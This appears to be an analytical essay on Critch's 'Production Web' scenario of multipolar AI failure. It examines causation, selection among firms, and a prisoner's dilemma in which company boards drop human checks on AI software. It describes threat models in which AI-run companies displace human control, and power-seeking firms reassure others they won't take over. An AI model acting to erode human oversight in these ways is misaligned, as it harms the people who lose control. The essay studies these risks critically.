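Even with its feedback loop filled in, the Production Web consists of actions by people, companies and programs. Someone could list all of them without mentioning competitive pressure. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch attributes the extinction both to the combined behaviour of many agents (the agent-focused attribution) and to the pressure to produce (the agent-agnostic one). He thinks the remedies suggested by the two attributions are arguably both necessary.

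Critch's comparison with chemistry and biology sets a higher standard than compatibility. Biology is worth having alongside chemistry because its generalisations hold across large chemical differences. For example, predators, whether foxes or ladybirds, keep down the numbers of their prey. Critch needs competitive pressure to support similar generalisations about companies that differ in their goals and in who runs them.

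### Ten companies and the "but for" test

The everyday test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into a theory in 1973, and it is still the best-known theory of its kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

Suppose ten freight companies compete for the same customers and are all considering handing their decisions to software. Company A goes first. If A had held back, B would have gone first, and if B had held back too, C would have. So the industry would have automated without A, or without any other single company. Taken at face value, the counterfactual test implies that no company caused the industry to automate.

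Philosophers call this preemption, because A's action forestalls a backup that was ready to do the same thing. Doubts about how Lewis's theory handled preemption led him to revise the theory fairly radically. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, favours controlling for the other possible causes. If a court had barred the other nine companies from using the software, automation would have reached the industry only if A adopted it, so A counts as a cause after all.

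The example shows that it mattered very little which company went first. It doesn't follow that no company caused the automation just because any of them would have done the same. The competitive pressure passes the plain but-for test, since none of the ten companies would have had much reason to automate if customers hadn't been moving to whichever carrier was quickest. But the ten companies together also pass, because automation could not have arrived if none of them had adopted it. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer either of Critch's attributions.

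### Explaining by position

In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Darren Bradley retells and criticises an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a fox eats a rabbit. One can explain the death by saying that the rabbit came within reach of that fox, or that there were many foxes nearby. Garfinkel preferred the second explanation, because a rabbit that escaped this fox would probably have met another. The encounter therefore explains only why this fox, rather than another, ate the rabbit.

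*What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger 2015) develops Garfinkel's other well-known example, in which an instructor decides before an exam to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs to a class of fifty. Mary writes an original and thoughtful paper and gets the A. Her originality doesn't fully explain this, because if several students had written original papers, only one could have got the A. She got it because her paper was the best. If the instructor had marked each paper on its own merits, 3<sup>50</sup> sets of grades would have been possible, and the curve allows only about one in 230 million of them. Explaining Mary's grade by her rank under the curve is a structural explanation, which explains what happens to something by its place in a larger arrangement. The place is distinct from whoever occupies it, so the explanation depends on Mary's rank and not on unrelated facts about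 her, such as her birthplace.

Some collections have no structure. Haslanger compares a dog treat stuffed inside a ball, which ends up wherever the ball rolls, with a treat in a thrown handful. Being part of the handful explains little about where that treat landed, because the other treats did not constrain it. Each freight company's decisions depend on its rivals, because a faster rival takes its customers. Critch's agent-focused attribution refers to the "aggregate behavior" of the agents, which would be a good description if each company decided in isolation.

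A market is a looser constraint than a grading curve, though, because a company can decline to automate and accept the losses, while a student can't opt out of the curve. *What is social structural explanation?* (2023) holds that structures explain by acting as causal constraints, and on that view much will depend on how tightly the market constrains companies. Even a constraint as tight as the curve guarantees only that there will be one A, not that Mary will get it. Competition might likewise explain why some freight company automated without explaining why company A did.

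Pettit and the philosopher Frank Jackson related the general fact to the particular one in another way, which they called program explanation. Suppose someone heats water in a sealed glass until the glass cracks. A particular molecule may have cracked it, but because the water was boiling, some molecule or other was bound to. The boiling "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures a result that electrical events in the machine bring about. Mäki (2002), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 2*, notes that Jackson and Pettit distinguish causal efficacy from causal relevance and use the distinction to defend several kinds of social explanation, including structural ones. In the example, the molecule is causally efficacious, while the boiling is causally relevant even though it doesn't strike the glass itself.

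This suits Critch, who does not want to treat a process as an extra agent. Competitive pressure need not do anything beyond what the companies do, as long as it ensures that some company will automate. But nobody has shown that it ensures this, whereas physics explains why boiling water will contain a fast enough molecule.

### Robust processes and insensitive causes

Critch's use of "robust" is close to one in the philosophy of biology. In 1996 Kim Sterelny distinguished two ways of explaining an outcome, and Brigandt's *Different Types of Explanation across Biological Fields* illustrates them with the chicken's forelimb. An actual-sequence explanation traces the limb's evolution from fish fins to limbs with five digits and then to a wing with three. A robust-process explanation shows why the outcome would probably have arisen even by a different route. If three particular digits work best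 in a wing, natural selection will tend to leave those three, whichever of the others disappears first.

The Production Web stories are actual sequences, and the process that Critch thinks they share would give a robust-process explanation of how they end. Brigandt points out that one kind of explanation does not provide the other. A historian could know month by month how the freight industry automated without knowing whether it would still have automated if events had gone differently.

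Another of Brigandt's examples shows that robustness can be partial. Temperature influences whether a crocodile embryo becomes male or female, but the embryo reliably becomes one or the other because feedback among its molecules keeps it on whichever path it has taken. Similarly, once an industry had begun to automate, replacing a few boards might change nothing, though different boards at the start might have sent it down another path.

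Woodward separates how much an effect depends on its cause from how sensitive that dependence is to circumstances. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle shatters. It would also have shattered if she had thrown a little earlier, or on a somewhat windier day, or if she and the bottle had both been ten feet to the right, so the dependence is insensitive. Now suppose that Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. The breakage depends on the scratch only because of the promise, so this dependence is sensitive, and most people would find it odd to say that the scratch broke the bottle.

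Each of these claims depends on two conditional statements: if the cause occurs, the effect follows; and if the cause does not occur, neither does the effect. Woodward argues that people care more about whether the first would still hold in other circumstances than about whether the second would. Suppose A's chief executive bought the software after a quarrel with the head of scheduling. Saying that the quarrel brought automation to the industry is rather like blaming the scratched nose, because the claim holds only for that executive, that quarrel and software that happened to be on sale. The pressure is a less sensitive cause than the quarrel if it would have led other executives to automate for other reasons.

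Woodward doesn't deny that sensitive causes are causes, and a claim can be insensitive without being causal. For example, the sun would have risen the next day whichever company automated first. Critch needs the outcome to depend on the pressure and to still occur if the agents are different.

### Whether the agents already do all the work

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the pressure is a cause. On this view, automation arrived because particular boards signed particular contracts. Those decisions and their consequences were enough to bring it about, so the pressure played no causal role. Jaegwon Kim made a similar argument about the mind, which seems to have no causal role if the brain's activity is already enough to produce the effect.

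The argument fails for a single company. Much of the pressure on B consists of earlier actions by A and the customers, which are ordinary causes that gave B's board its reason to act. The sceptic has a stronger case for the industry as a whole. The companies' own actions make up a large part of the pressure, so listing the pressure as a further cause would count those actions twice.

Bradley's criticism of Garfinkel strengthens the sceptic's case. Garfinkel made the detailed explanation look useless by mentioning one fox and leaving out the rest. If one instead lists the positions of 200 foxes and contrasts this with a case in which there were only nine, the detailed account explains the rabbit's death perfectly well. Similarly, a full record of what all ten companies and their customers did would include the pressure without using the word "pressure".

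But Bradley's own theory allows for Critch's account. It divides an explanation into a basis, which gives the particular facts, and a link, which is a generalisation that connects those facts to the result. In a good explanation, the basis is as detailed as possible and the link is as general as possible. When Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, the best explanation has "Bob coughed" as its basis and "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" as its link.

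In the freight industry, the basis might be that A's board bought the software in March after losing two contracts. The link might be that companies of a certain sort automate when they lose business to faster rivals. The basis includes the agents, while the link is agent-agnostic. Critch's two attributions would then be parts of one explanation, and so more closely related than chemistry and biology are. The sceptic may be right that only the agents bring about the outcome, but we need the link to tell what other agents would have done in their place.

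One commenter on Critch's post objected on more practical grounds that most of the danger comes from agency and that the post directs attention to the wrong problems. This would be right if the AI systems' own goals led to the same outcome without any competition, but philosophy can't settle whether they would.

### A form of the claim that could turn out false

Let *C* = 1 when the pressure is present and *C* = 0 when somebody has removed it. Let *a* be one way of filling the roles, meaning a list of which board, program or regulator occupies each place, and let *K* be a class of such lists, described in advance. *O* is the outcome within some stated period. The process is agent-agnostic over *K* if, for every *a* in *K*,

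*P*(*O* | *C* = 1, *a*) ≥ *h* and *P*(*O* | *C* = 0, *a*) ≤ *l*,

where *h* is high, say 0.9, and *l* is low, say 0.2. In words, the outcome is likely for every set of agents in the class when the pressure is present, and unlikely for the same agents when someone removes it.

If the outcome were likely even without the pressure, something else may be causing it, perhaps that the software had become very cheap. The agents must also be the same with and without the pressure. Observing that companies in sheltered industries automate less would not be enough, because those companies may differ in other ways. An experimenter can keep the same agents and change their incentives, then repeat the comparison with other agents. Both steps are easier in a laboratory than in an economy.

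The probabilities can differ for each *a*, as long as all of them stay on the right side of the thresholds. *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) introduces a related idea, conditional irrelevance, which *Autonomy generalised* develops. Once the higher-level facts are fixed, some lower-level details stop mattering, though others may still matter. For example, automation could depend on whether the company has shareholders but not on who its chief executive is.

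The pressure is harder to define. If a new company replaces one of the ten, the other nine keep up the pressure. If companies that refuse to compete on speed replace all ten, most of the pressure disappears, although nobody meant to remove it. To keep *C* fixed while the agents change, one has to define it by the rules and the customers. For example, *C* = 1 could mean that customers may switch carriers freely and that no law limits automation. Pressure also comes in degrees. Critch wants to reduce it to a "tolerable level", and admits that defining that level in any given domain will take more work.

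### The ten companies in numbers

Suppose *O* means that at least one of the ten companies automates within a year. If each decides independently and has a probability *p* of automating, then

*P*(*O*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>.

If *p* is 0.30 for each company under pressure and 0.01 without it, the chance that at least one automates is about 97% under pressure and 10% without. Replacing A with a company that will never automate lowers the chance under pressure to 96%, a drop of about one percentage point, while removing the pressure lowers it by about 88 points.

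Other agents give other results:

| Companies | *p* under pressure | *P*(*O*) under pressure | *p* without pressure | *P*(*O*) without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 97% | 0.01 | 10% |
| Cautious | 0.10 | 65% | 0.01 | 10% |
| Enthusiastic | 0.40 | 99% | 0.20 | 89% |

With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.2, the claim is true only of the ordinary companies. The cautious ones resist the pressure too often. The enthusiastic ones would probably automate without it, so their enthusiasm explains more than the pressure does. The claim is therefore false of any class that includes either group.

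The number of companies also matters. With a hundred cautious companies, at least one will almost certainly automate under pressure, but there is also a 63% chance that at least one would do so without it. As an industry grows, it becomes more likely that some company will take a given step even without pressure, so it is harder to attribute the step to the pressure.

These figures are for a single first mover, but in Critch's story nearly everyone follows. If ten ordinary companies decided independently, the chance of all ten automating in the same year would be about six in a million. For automation to spread from one company to an industry, each company's move has to make the next more likely, which is the feedback loop that Elster's test requires.

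### How the claim becomes empty

Interventionist philosophers such as Woodward hold that a cause is something one could change to change the effect. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* that their criteria can favour explanations so general that they are virtually vacuous. Agent-agnosticism runs the same risk, because widening the class of agents always looks like an improvement.

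The claim that the agents are interchangeable is empty if nobody states which class of agents it covers. Ten monasteries that carried freight as a charity might never automate, however many customers they lost. A defender could reply that Critch did not have monasteries in mind, but without saying which agents do count, the defender could give this reply to any counterexample. A review of Critch's post found an unstated restriction in its stories, which assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change, whereas big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. It is legitimate to limit the claim to efficient companies, as long as one says so and doesn't then apply it to the rest.

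The class of substitute agents will probably have to be defined partly by what the agents want. *Social structural explanation* distinguishes structural explanations that don't depend on psychology from those that do. A grading curve limits the number of As whatever the students think of it, but losing customers leads a company's board to change course only if the board minds losing them. If companies that didn't change course went out of business, selection could still produce the outcome. AI systems aligned with their users will be the hardest substitutes to include in the class.

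The claim also becomes empty if the description of the agents already contains the outcome. Suppose somebody says that competition leads to automation whichever firms survive, but counts a firm as surviving only if it has kept pace by automating. Then the surviving firms are automated by definition. Molière mocked this kind of explanation with a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive" power, meaning a power to put people to sleep. As Bradley says of a similar example, we learn nothing about the world from the link between such a power and sleep.

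Bliss and Fernandez (2010), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, find a related limit in Jackson and Pettit's account, which they think works for "higher-level" properties but not for "higher-order" ones. In the usual terminology, something has a higher-order property by having some other property that plays a certain role. For example, nobody could tell before a glass cracks that the water in it has "whatever property cracks glasses", although anyone with a thermometer could tell that the water is boiling.

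The numerical example would have the same fault if one defined ordinary companies by how likely they are to automate. With ten companies, *P*(*O*) exceeds 0.9 whenever *p* is above about 0.21. If "ordinary" meant "having a *p* of at least 0.21 under pressure", half of the claim would follow by arithmetic. One should instead describe the companies by other features, such as thin margins and shareholders who can dismiss the board, and then find out what *p* is. The pressure also needs an independent description, because if it means whatever makes companies automate, then it makes them automate by definition. A better measure would be how many customers a company loses when its deliveries take a day longer than its rivals'.

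Critch's restaurant example avoids the problem, because anyone can see who is at the front of the group without knowing who is choosing the path. His treatment of governments in the Production Web is less careful, because the description "governments that eventually fall behind" already contains much of the outcome. He would need to identify the governments some other way, perhaps by their staff, budgets and legal powers, and then show that such governments lose track of companies under competitive pressure but keep up with the same companies when that pressure is absent.

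## Selection among competing firms

Of the feedback loops that might drive the Production Web, selection best supports Critch's argument, because it can change an industry without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose two freight companies each carry half of an industry's goods. Company A leaves 60% of its decisions to software and company B leaves 20%, so software makes about 40% of the industry's decisions. A delivers faster, wins customers from B and spends the profit on more trucks. Once A carries 60% of the goods, software makes 44% of the industry's decisions, although neither company has automated a larger share of its own.

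The loop has four steps. Companies differ in how far they automate, the difference affects how fast they grow or whether they survive, market share moves to the faster-growing ones, and the make-up of the industry changes. Because automation helps companies grow, it becomes more common in the industry.

The average would also have reached 44% if A and B had each automated another four percentage points and kept their shares. But that increase would have resulted from the decisions of two boards, and other boards might have decided differently. Only the first history is an example of selection, but someone who knows only the industry average can't tell it from the second.

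### The replicator equation

Let *x*<sub>i</sub> be company *i*'s share of the industry and *g*<sub>i</sub> its growth rate. The replicator equation, which biologists use for variants competing in a population, gives the change in its share:

d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>i</sub>(*g*<sub>i</sub> − *ḡ*), where *ḡ* = Σ *x*<sub>j</sub>*g*<sub>j</sub>.

Here *ḡ* is the average growth rate, weighted by each company's share. A company gains share if it grows faster than this average and loses share if it grows more slowly, so a company that grows at 3% a year loses share in an industry that grows at 5%.

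This is only arithmetic, and it would hold even if companies grew or shrank at random. It becomes part of an explanation when *g*<sub>i</sub> depends on something about the company, such as how much it has automated.

With just two types of company, automated and traditional, let *x* be the automated share and *d* the gap between their growth rates. The equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *d* · *x*(1 − *x*), and the time it takes the automated share to climb from 10% to 90% is ln 81 / *d*, or about 4.4 / *d*. (Closures count too, since they reduce the growth rate of the type they belong to.)

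| Automated companies' growth advantage, in percentage points a year | Years to go from 10% to 90% of the industry |
|---|---|
| 1 | 439 |
| 5 | 88 |
| 20 | 22 |
| 88 | 5 |

In Critch's scenario, software and robots replace the human workers at most of the web's companies within a few years. For selection alone to work that fast, automated companies would need an advantage like the one in the last row. If the advantage is nearer to 5 points, something other than selection must cause most of the replacement.

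If each type's growth rate stays fixed, selection can't raise the average above the rate of the fastest type already present, and it stops once that type has taken over. Critch's progression requires the pace to keep rising, so companies would have to keep introducing faster methods.

In the Production Web, automated companies' growth advantage rises with their share of the industry, because they benefit from having automated partners. Suppose that *d* = 0.10*x* − 0.02, where *d* is that advantage and *x* is their share. Automated companies then grow more slowly than traditional ones below a 20% share and faster above it. An industry that starts at 15% drifts back to human management, and one that starts at 25% automates almost completely. The outcome may depend on what a few early companies chose to do.

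### Success without foresight

Economists used selection to avoid assumptions about motives long before Critch. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive if they actually make a profit, whether through reasoning or luck. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where the traffic will be, even though no driver planned ahead. Moving the petrol to another road changes which travellers get through, and therefore where the traffic is, without any driver changing route.

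One of Alchian's examples is very close to Critch's subject. In it, wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. They may all be telling the truth, but the firms that happened to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm ends up using less labour. This does not require capitalists to act together as a class, the element Elster found missing from the Marxist account of labour-saving inventions.

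Alchian argued that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, so competition does not necessarily produce the best possible firms. In a race, somebody wins "even if all the competitors loaf." How common a practice becomes depends on both how often firms try it and how well it survives. A company that kept people in charge and still matched its rivals' speed might do very well, but selection can't favour such a company unless somebody founds one.

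He also warned against inferring too much from survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, if a handful of heavily automated companies had prospered for decades, that would not show that automation was the reason unless one also knew how many companies had tried it and closed.

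Firms do learn, and Alchian included this in his account as imitation. Companies copy whatever the visibly successful ones have in common, and when they copy badly they sometimes innovate by accident. Imitation can spread a practice much faster than the growth of some firms and the closure of others. If firms switch to a more successful method at a rate proportional to its advantage, the replicator equation can describe imitation too, so a good fit to the equation doesn't show that individual firms kept the same methods. Imitation also makes the spread of a practice depend again on what boards notice and believe. A board that credits a rival's success to good drivers, for example, will look for similar drivers instead of adopting the rival's software.

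### When the fittest firm does not win

Sidney Winter, later joined by Richard Nelson, turned the idea into models and helped to found evolutionary economics, which studies how firms' routines spread or die out. Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* that firms in these models grow by reinvesting their earnings, so those that maximise profit have the most to reinvest and eventually dominate. In Nelson and Winter's most elaborate model, unprofitable firms also search for better methods while they shrink, so selection and learning happen at the same time.

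The result that profit-maximisers win depends on holding prices fixed and giving every firm the same technology. Blume and Easley showed in earlier work that if prices depend on which firms are in the market, the ranking of firms can change as the mix of firms changes. The process may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. For example, automated freight companies might be cheaper to run while there are few of them, but as they multiply they could bid up the price of the computing they all need.

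Critch told commenters on his post that entities with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend to beat entities that want those resources for something else. A model by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner also supports him, because in it serving the owners shortens a firm's life. The owners choose how much of the firm's earnings to reinvest and how much to take out as dividends. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends never holds more than a certain amount of cash, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The firms most likely to survive therefore follow a different rule from the one that is best for their owners.

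The theory of investors also supports him. An investor whose share of total wealth has a higher expected growth rate than anyone else's eventually owns everything. In the simplest models, this investor saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else and bets according to the true probabilities. But Blume and Easley describe markets that offer no way to insure against some risks, where over-optimistic investors push up asset prices. Investors with accurate beliefs sensibly respond by consuming more now and saving less, so they eventually lose their share of wealth. Enthusiasts for automation might come to own an economy in the same way, even if they are wrong about automation.

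These are results about the very long run, and the argument between Critch and his commenters was mostly about how long that is.

### Saving 95% against saving 99%

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted that those who reinvest everything gain on those who don't, but he thought they gain very slowly. In his example, if the average savings rate is 99% and yours is 95%, your share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

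The fall is smaller than that if wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate. When the economy has grown by a factor *G*, a person who saves a fraction *s* while the average is *s̄* will have her original share multiplied by

*G*<sup>(*s*/*s̄*) − 1</sup>.

For *s* = 0.95, *s̄* = 0.99 and *G* = 10,000, this is about 0.69, a fall of 31%. Her share would not halve until the economy had grown by a factor of about 28 million. So the correct figure strengthens Christiano's point.

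The calculation treats savings as a fraction of income. If they are instead a fraction of everything a person owns, as in the models that Blume and Easley review, each round of saving multiplies her share by 0.95/0.99, so it halves in 17 rounds however little the economy grows. With one round a year and 3% annual growth, the economy takes about 312 years to grow 10,000-fold, and by then she has practically nothing left. But she spends 5% of her wealth each year and earns only about 4% on it, so she is living off her capital, and her decline can be explained without a theory of selection.

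Christiano also thought that keeping people safe and at their present standard of living would cost little. If that cost is a fixed amount, the case is stronger than his own example suggests. Let *W*<sub>0</sub> be a group's starting wealth, *r* the rate of return and *c* what the group spends each year on its people. Compared with a rival that starts equally rich and reinvests everything, the group's wealth never falls below a fraction

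1 − *c*/(*rW*<sub>0</sub>).

A group that spends 5% of its initial income on its people therefore ends up at most 5% behind, no matter how long growth continues.

This would fail if the cost of keeping people alive rose with the economy. Machines might bid up the price of land and water until that cost took the same fraction of income as before, and the first formula would apply again. It would also fail if the group could not keep what it owned. Christiano thought taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than low savers lose to this kind of competition. He thought low-tax countries might win out eventually, but expected that to happen even more slowly and to have a small effect compared with the wealth that changes hands in wars.

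### Whether human values are a handicap

Christiano cited an argument by Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-run future of AI, about two civilisations colonising an empty universe. One wants only to expand as fast as possible, while the other wants to fill the universe with happy people. The argument disputes the idea that the first must win because it devotes no resources to happiness.

Shulman answers that the second can expand just as fast and pursue happiness later. Its probes need to carry only a little more information than the rival's, to tell them what to do once they have run out of places to reach. He guessed that this might slow them by a trillionth, so that they would cover 9,999,999,999.99 light-years while the others covered ten billion. Over an infinite distance, even that lag would lose them the race. But the expansion of space limits how far anyone can travel, so the race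 ends long before the difference matters. Digital copies can also carry error-correcting codes, which make a probe's goals much less likely to drift than an animal's genes are to mutate.

The economist Robin Hanson agreed, provided that the civilisation has enough foresight and self-control to wait. This is a demanding condition for people, though Shulman replied that it may not be for probes.

Selection acts on what competitors do, so two firms that save, build and trade in the same way will grow at the same rate, even if only one intends to spend the proceeds on its owners' grandchildren. Anyone who claims that competition eliminates concern for people therefore has to show that this concern changes what a firm does while it is still competing.

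Critch accepted that supporting humans would be a small burden in the long run. He worried about the early years, when several powers have advanced AI and small advantages might still decide who leads. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Inside A, a subculture that puts efficient business first grows so gradually that the leaders of A and B never meet to restrain it. It makes A more productive, perhaps through fully automated companies, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power to suppress the subculture, and B allows a similar one to develop to keep up.

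Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest now to have more influence later. Critch replied that the easiest way to do this will often be to invest in the power-seeking companies or copy them, which spreads such companies further. Because these companies share a goal, they can coordinate. They also have a reason to persuade everyone else that they won't take over.

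Christiano agreed that the subculture would have an advantage at that stage, but this did not answer his question. People copy a rival because it is already doing better. In the replicator equation, copying can enlarge a gap between rivals, but it doesn't explain why the gap arose or why it favours the people who care least about human life.

Wei Dai, a writer on AI and decision theory, had suggested that groups whose members share the same values might outcompete mixed groups because they coordinate better, and that AI might increase this advantage. Critch thought this also helped explain the Production Web, where the parts of each culture devoted to production cooperate so well with one another that they overwhelm the cultures they came from.

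Christiano tested this with the example of American and Chinese widget makers. For the theory to work, they would have to help each other more than their countries do, for instance by sharing production knowledge. But an American firm that gave its knowledge away would do worse than one that sold it, so competition would remove the generous firms. The United States would already want its widget makers to sell the knowledge for as much as possible. Similarly, he expected a monopoly inside the web to charge its customers whatever earned it the most, rather than sell at cost because it and its customers all valued production.

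Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to lower the prices they charge each other if both gained. That is true, but any two profit-seeking companies have the same reason to make such a deal, including companies that plan to spend the profit on people. The example shows that good bargainers have an advantage, but not that indifference to humans makes a company better at bargaining.

Critch's reply is most promising when he suggests that companies may find it easier to bargain over simple objectives, such as more output, than over complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. Two firms can write and check a contract about tonnes of steel much more easily than one about whether people are living well. If firms sign many deals of the first kind and few of the second, companies with simple aims could grow faster without anyone preferring them. This would give the subculture the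 initial advantage that Christiano asked about. But this is a hypothesis, and Critch gives no evidence of how large the advantage would be.

### What measurements of market selection have found

Economists can measure how much of an industry's progress comes from selection by splitting the rise in its average productivity, or output per unit of input, into improvements inside firms and shifts in market share between firms. The rise from 40% to 44% in the freight example could be split in the same way. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth*, did this for manufacturing in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that learning inside firms contributed more to productivity growth than selection between firms, and that larger firms contributed most to that learning.

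Dosi and colleagues also tested whether more productive firms grow faster, as selection requires. They found only a weak relationship in all four countries. A firm's growth depended more on changes in its relative productivity than on its initial level. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

Large samples of Italian and French industrial firms suggest that the loop breaks down between profit and growth. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (Secchi, 2010) reports that more efficient firms were persistently more profitable, but that neither efficiency nor profit had much, if any, relation to growth. The firms in Nelson and Winter's model reinvest what they earn, whereas many real firms evidently earn more than their rivals for years without taking over the market.

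None of these studies measures AI adoption, and their firms mostly make physical goods. To double its output, a manufacturer has to find a site, machines and staff. A company run by software may be able to double its management capacity by renting more computers, so a small advantage could lead to growth much faster, although a freight company, for example, would still need more trucks.

Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't isn't enough to show whether adoption itself brings growth or survival, since the adopters may have had more cash to begin with. A better comparison would follow similar companies that got access to the same system at different times, perhaps because a supplier released it in one country before another. It would also have to count companies that adopted AI and then closed, since leaving them out would make adoption look safer than it is. Even if adopters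 clearly became more productive, the earlier findings suggest that they might not gain market share as a result.

This gives some support to the objection that Critch's stories assume too much efficiency. The reviewer who raised it still considered the post one of the most important on its subject, and expected that more work on the scenarios could resolve most of the problem.

Weak selection allows a company to keep its human managers, but the company may still replace them. If firms mostly change by learning, an industry could automate quickly because its boards believe they must, even if hardly any firm has closed for failing to automate. Fear of falling behind might push firms to automate sooner than actual losses would. But beliefs would then explain much of the change, and a board that looked at the evidence on market share might decide that it could safely wait.

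### A target that keeps moving

Elster is doubtful about selection in society because circumstances change faster than institutions can adapt, and this doubt applies to firms too. In a footnote to his essay in the volume edited by Roemer, he mentions the view that firms literally evolve because some survive and others don't, and refers readers to "a vigorous rebuttal" by Nelson and Winter, the leading evolutionary economists.

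In the two-type model, the effect of selection depends on the growth gap between the two types of company, added up over time. If automated companies outgrow the others by 5 percentage points a year for four years and then lag by 5 points a year for the next four, their share ends up where it started. At the speeds in the table, a particular program for managing a company would probably be obsolete long before selection had spread it through an industry.

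A more general trait, such as quick decision-making, might last because it could remain an advantage through many generations of software. Critch needs only the general trait, since his argument doesn't depend on which product does the automating. He can therefore answer Elster's objection as long as speed remains an advantage. That might change if fast companies caused expensive accidents, or if customers or courts began to penalise them.

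Explaining automation by selection among firms has the form Elster asked for. Whether selection is strong enough is an empirical question, and measured selection on productivity has been weak. Where boards automate because they expect to grow, selection is at most a backup of the kind Pettit described.

The loop does not explain why companies would stop caring about people. That would require companies indifferent to human welfare to outgrow equally automated companies that reinvest just as much, and to do so because of their indifference. Critch's point about simple contracts suggests a possible mechanism, which researchers could look for by comparing equally automated companies whose owners have different goals.

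## Removing human checks to keep up with rivals

A board that expects to lose business by keeping people in charge can remove them before it loses any customers. Critch described how this might happen when Christiano asked why a well-behaved automated chief executive wouldn't simply explain to its board where things were heading.

In Critch's answer, the board at first holds regular check-ins to tell the software what it would like done differently. The board then notices that these meetings slow the company down, so it tells the software to make more and more decisions on its own. The software may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether software that runs a company this way counts as aligned,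 but the board has the same reason to cancel the meetings either way.

### Two boards and one check

Suppose two companies compete, and each board decides whether to keep its human checks. If both keep them, each gets a payoff of 3. If both drop them, neither gains on the other and both make more mistakes, so each gets 2. If only one drops them, it gets 4 and its slower rival gets 1.

| | B keeps its checks | B drops its checks |
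|---|---|---|
| A keeps its checks | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A drops its checks | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by dropping its checks whether B keeps its own (4 against 3) or drops them (2 against 1). Dropping is therefore what game theorists call the dominant choice. B is in the same position, so both boards drop their checks and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the boards rank the four outcomes in the same order as the workers in Elster's strike example.

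A penalty of 2 for dropping the checks makes keeping them the better choice. If only one rival drops them, it gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by keeping them. If both drop them, each gets 0, and either could get 1 by keeping its checks. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, because without a penalty, dropping the checks gains exactly one point whatever the other rival does. If inspectors catch only some offenders, a penalty of 2 works only when they catch more than half. The penalty could come from a law or from customers who leave after an accident.

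The boards might also keep their checks without a penalty if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each keeps its checks until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. The first to drop gains one point in that round and loses one in every later round. If a board values each round at a fraction *δ* of the round before, keeping the checks is at least as good as dropping them first when *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, or *δ* ≥ 1/2. This works only if each board can see whether the other still has its checks, which is hard to tell from outside. The arrangement also fails if a lead gained in one round is large enough to end the contest.

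All of this depends on the payoffs. If unchecked software made so many expensive mistakes that a board dropping its human checks alone got only 2.5, each board would do best by copying the other. The situation would then be stable whether both boards kept their checks or both dropped them, and they would need only some assurance about each other to stay with the better outcome.

Elster would accept this explanation because it has the same form as his account of the strike, but he would ask for evidence that real boards have these preferences.

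### What the idea of a process adds

Critch later agreed with Christiano that the stories Critch had written describe a bargaining failure, and said they would have been clearer if he had used those words more often. For a single choice between two boards, "prisoner's dilemma" explains about as much as "robust agent-agnostic process". It also shows which boards are interchangeable, namely those that rank the outcomes in this order. A board that valued human control at an extra two points would keep its checks even if the other board removed its own.

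The game also supports Critch's warning that changing one agent may not be enough. If both boards have dropped their checks and only A restores its own, A's payoff falls from 2 to 1 and B's rises from 2 to 4.

The table has no feedback, since dropping human checks is worth one point whether or not the rival has already dropped theirs. Feedback appears when companies face the choice repeatedly while everything else gets faster. Suppose a deal takes 20 days of work and a two-day review by the board. Skipping the review saves 9% of the time. Once software has cut the work to two days, skipping the same review saves half of the time. Each step that companies speed up increases the share of time they can save by dropping the remaining human steps, and dropping those steps raises the pace that rivals have to match.

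One commenter guessed that Critch was thinking of checks like this one, which stay easy to carry out but become uncompetitive, while Christiano expected checks to get harder as the systems became more capable. Reducing competition would leave time for a two-day review, but it wouldn't help a board that could no longer understand what it was reviewing.

So the idea of a process also predicts that removing one human check increases the pressure to remove the next, whoever sits on the board. This could be false. Companies might stop removing checks when they reach one that their insurers insist on, or one that makes them faster by catching mistakes early.

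### A race to build the first AI

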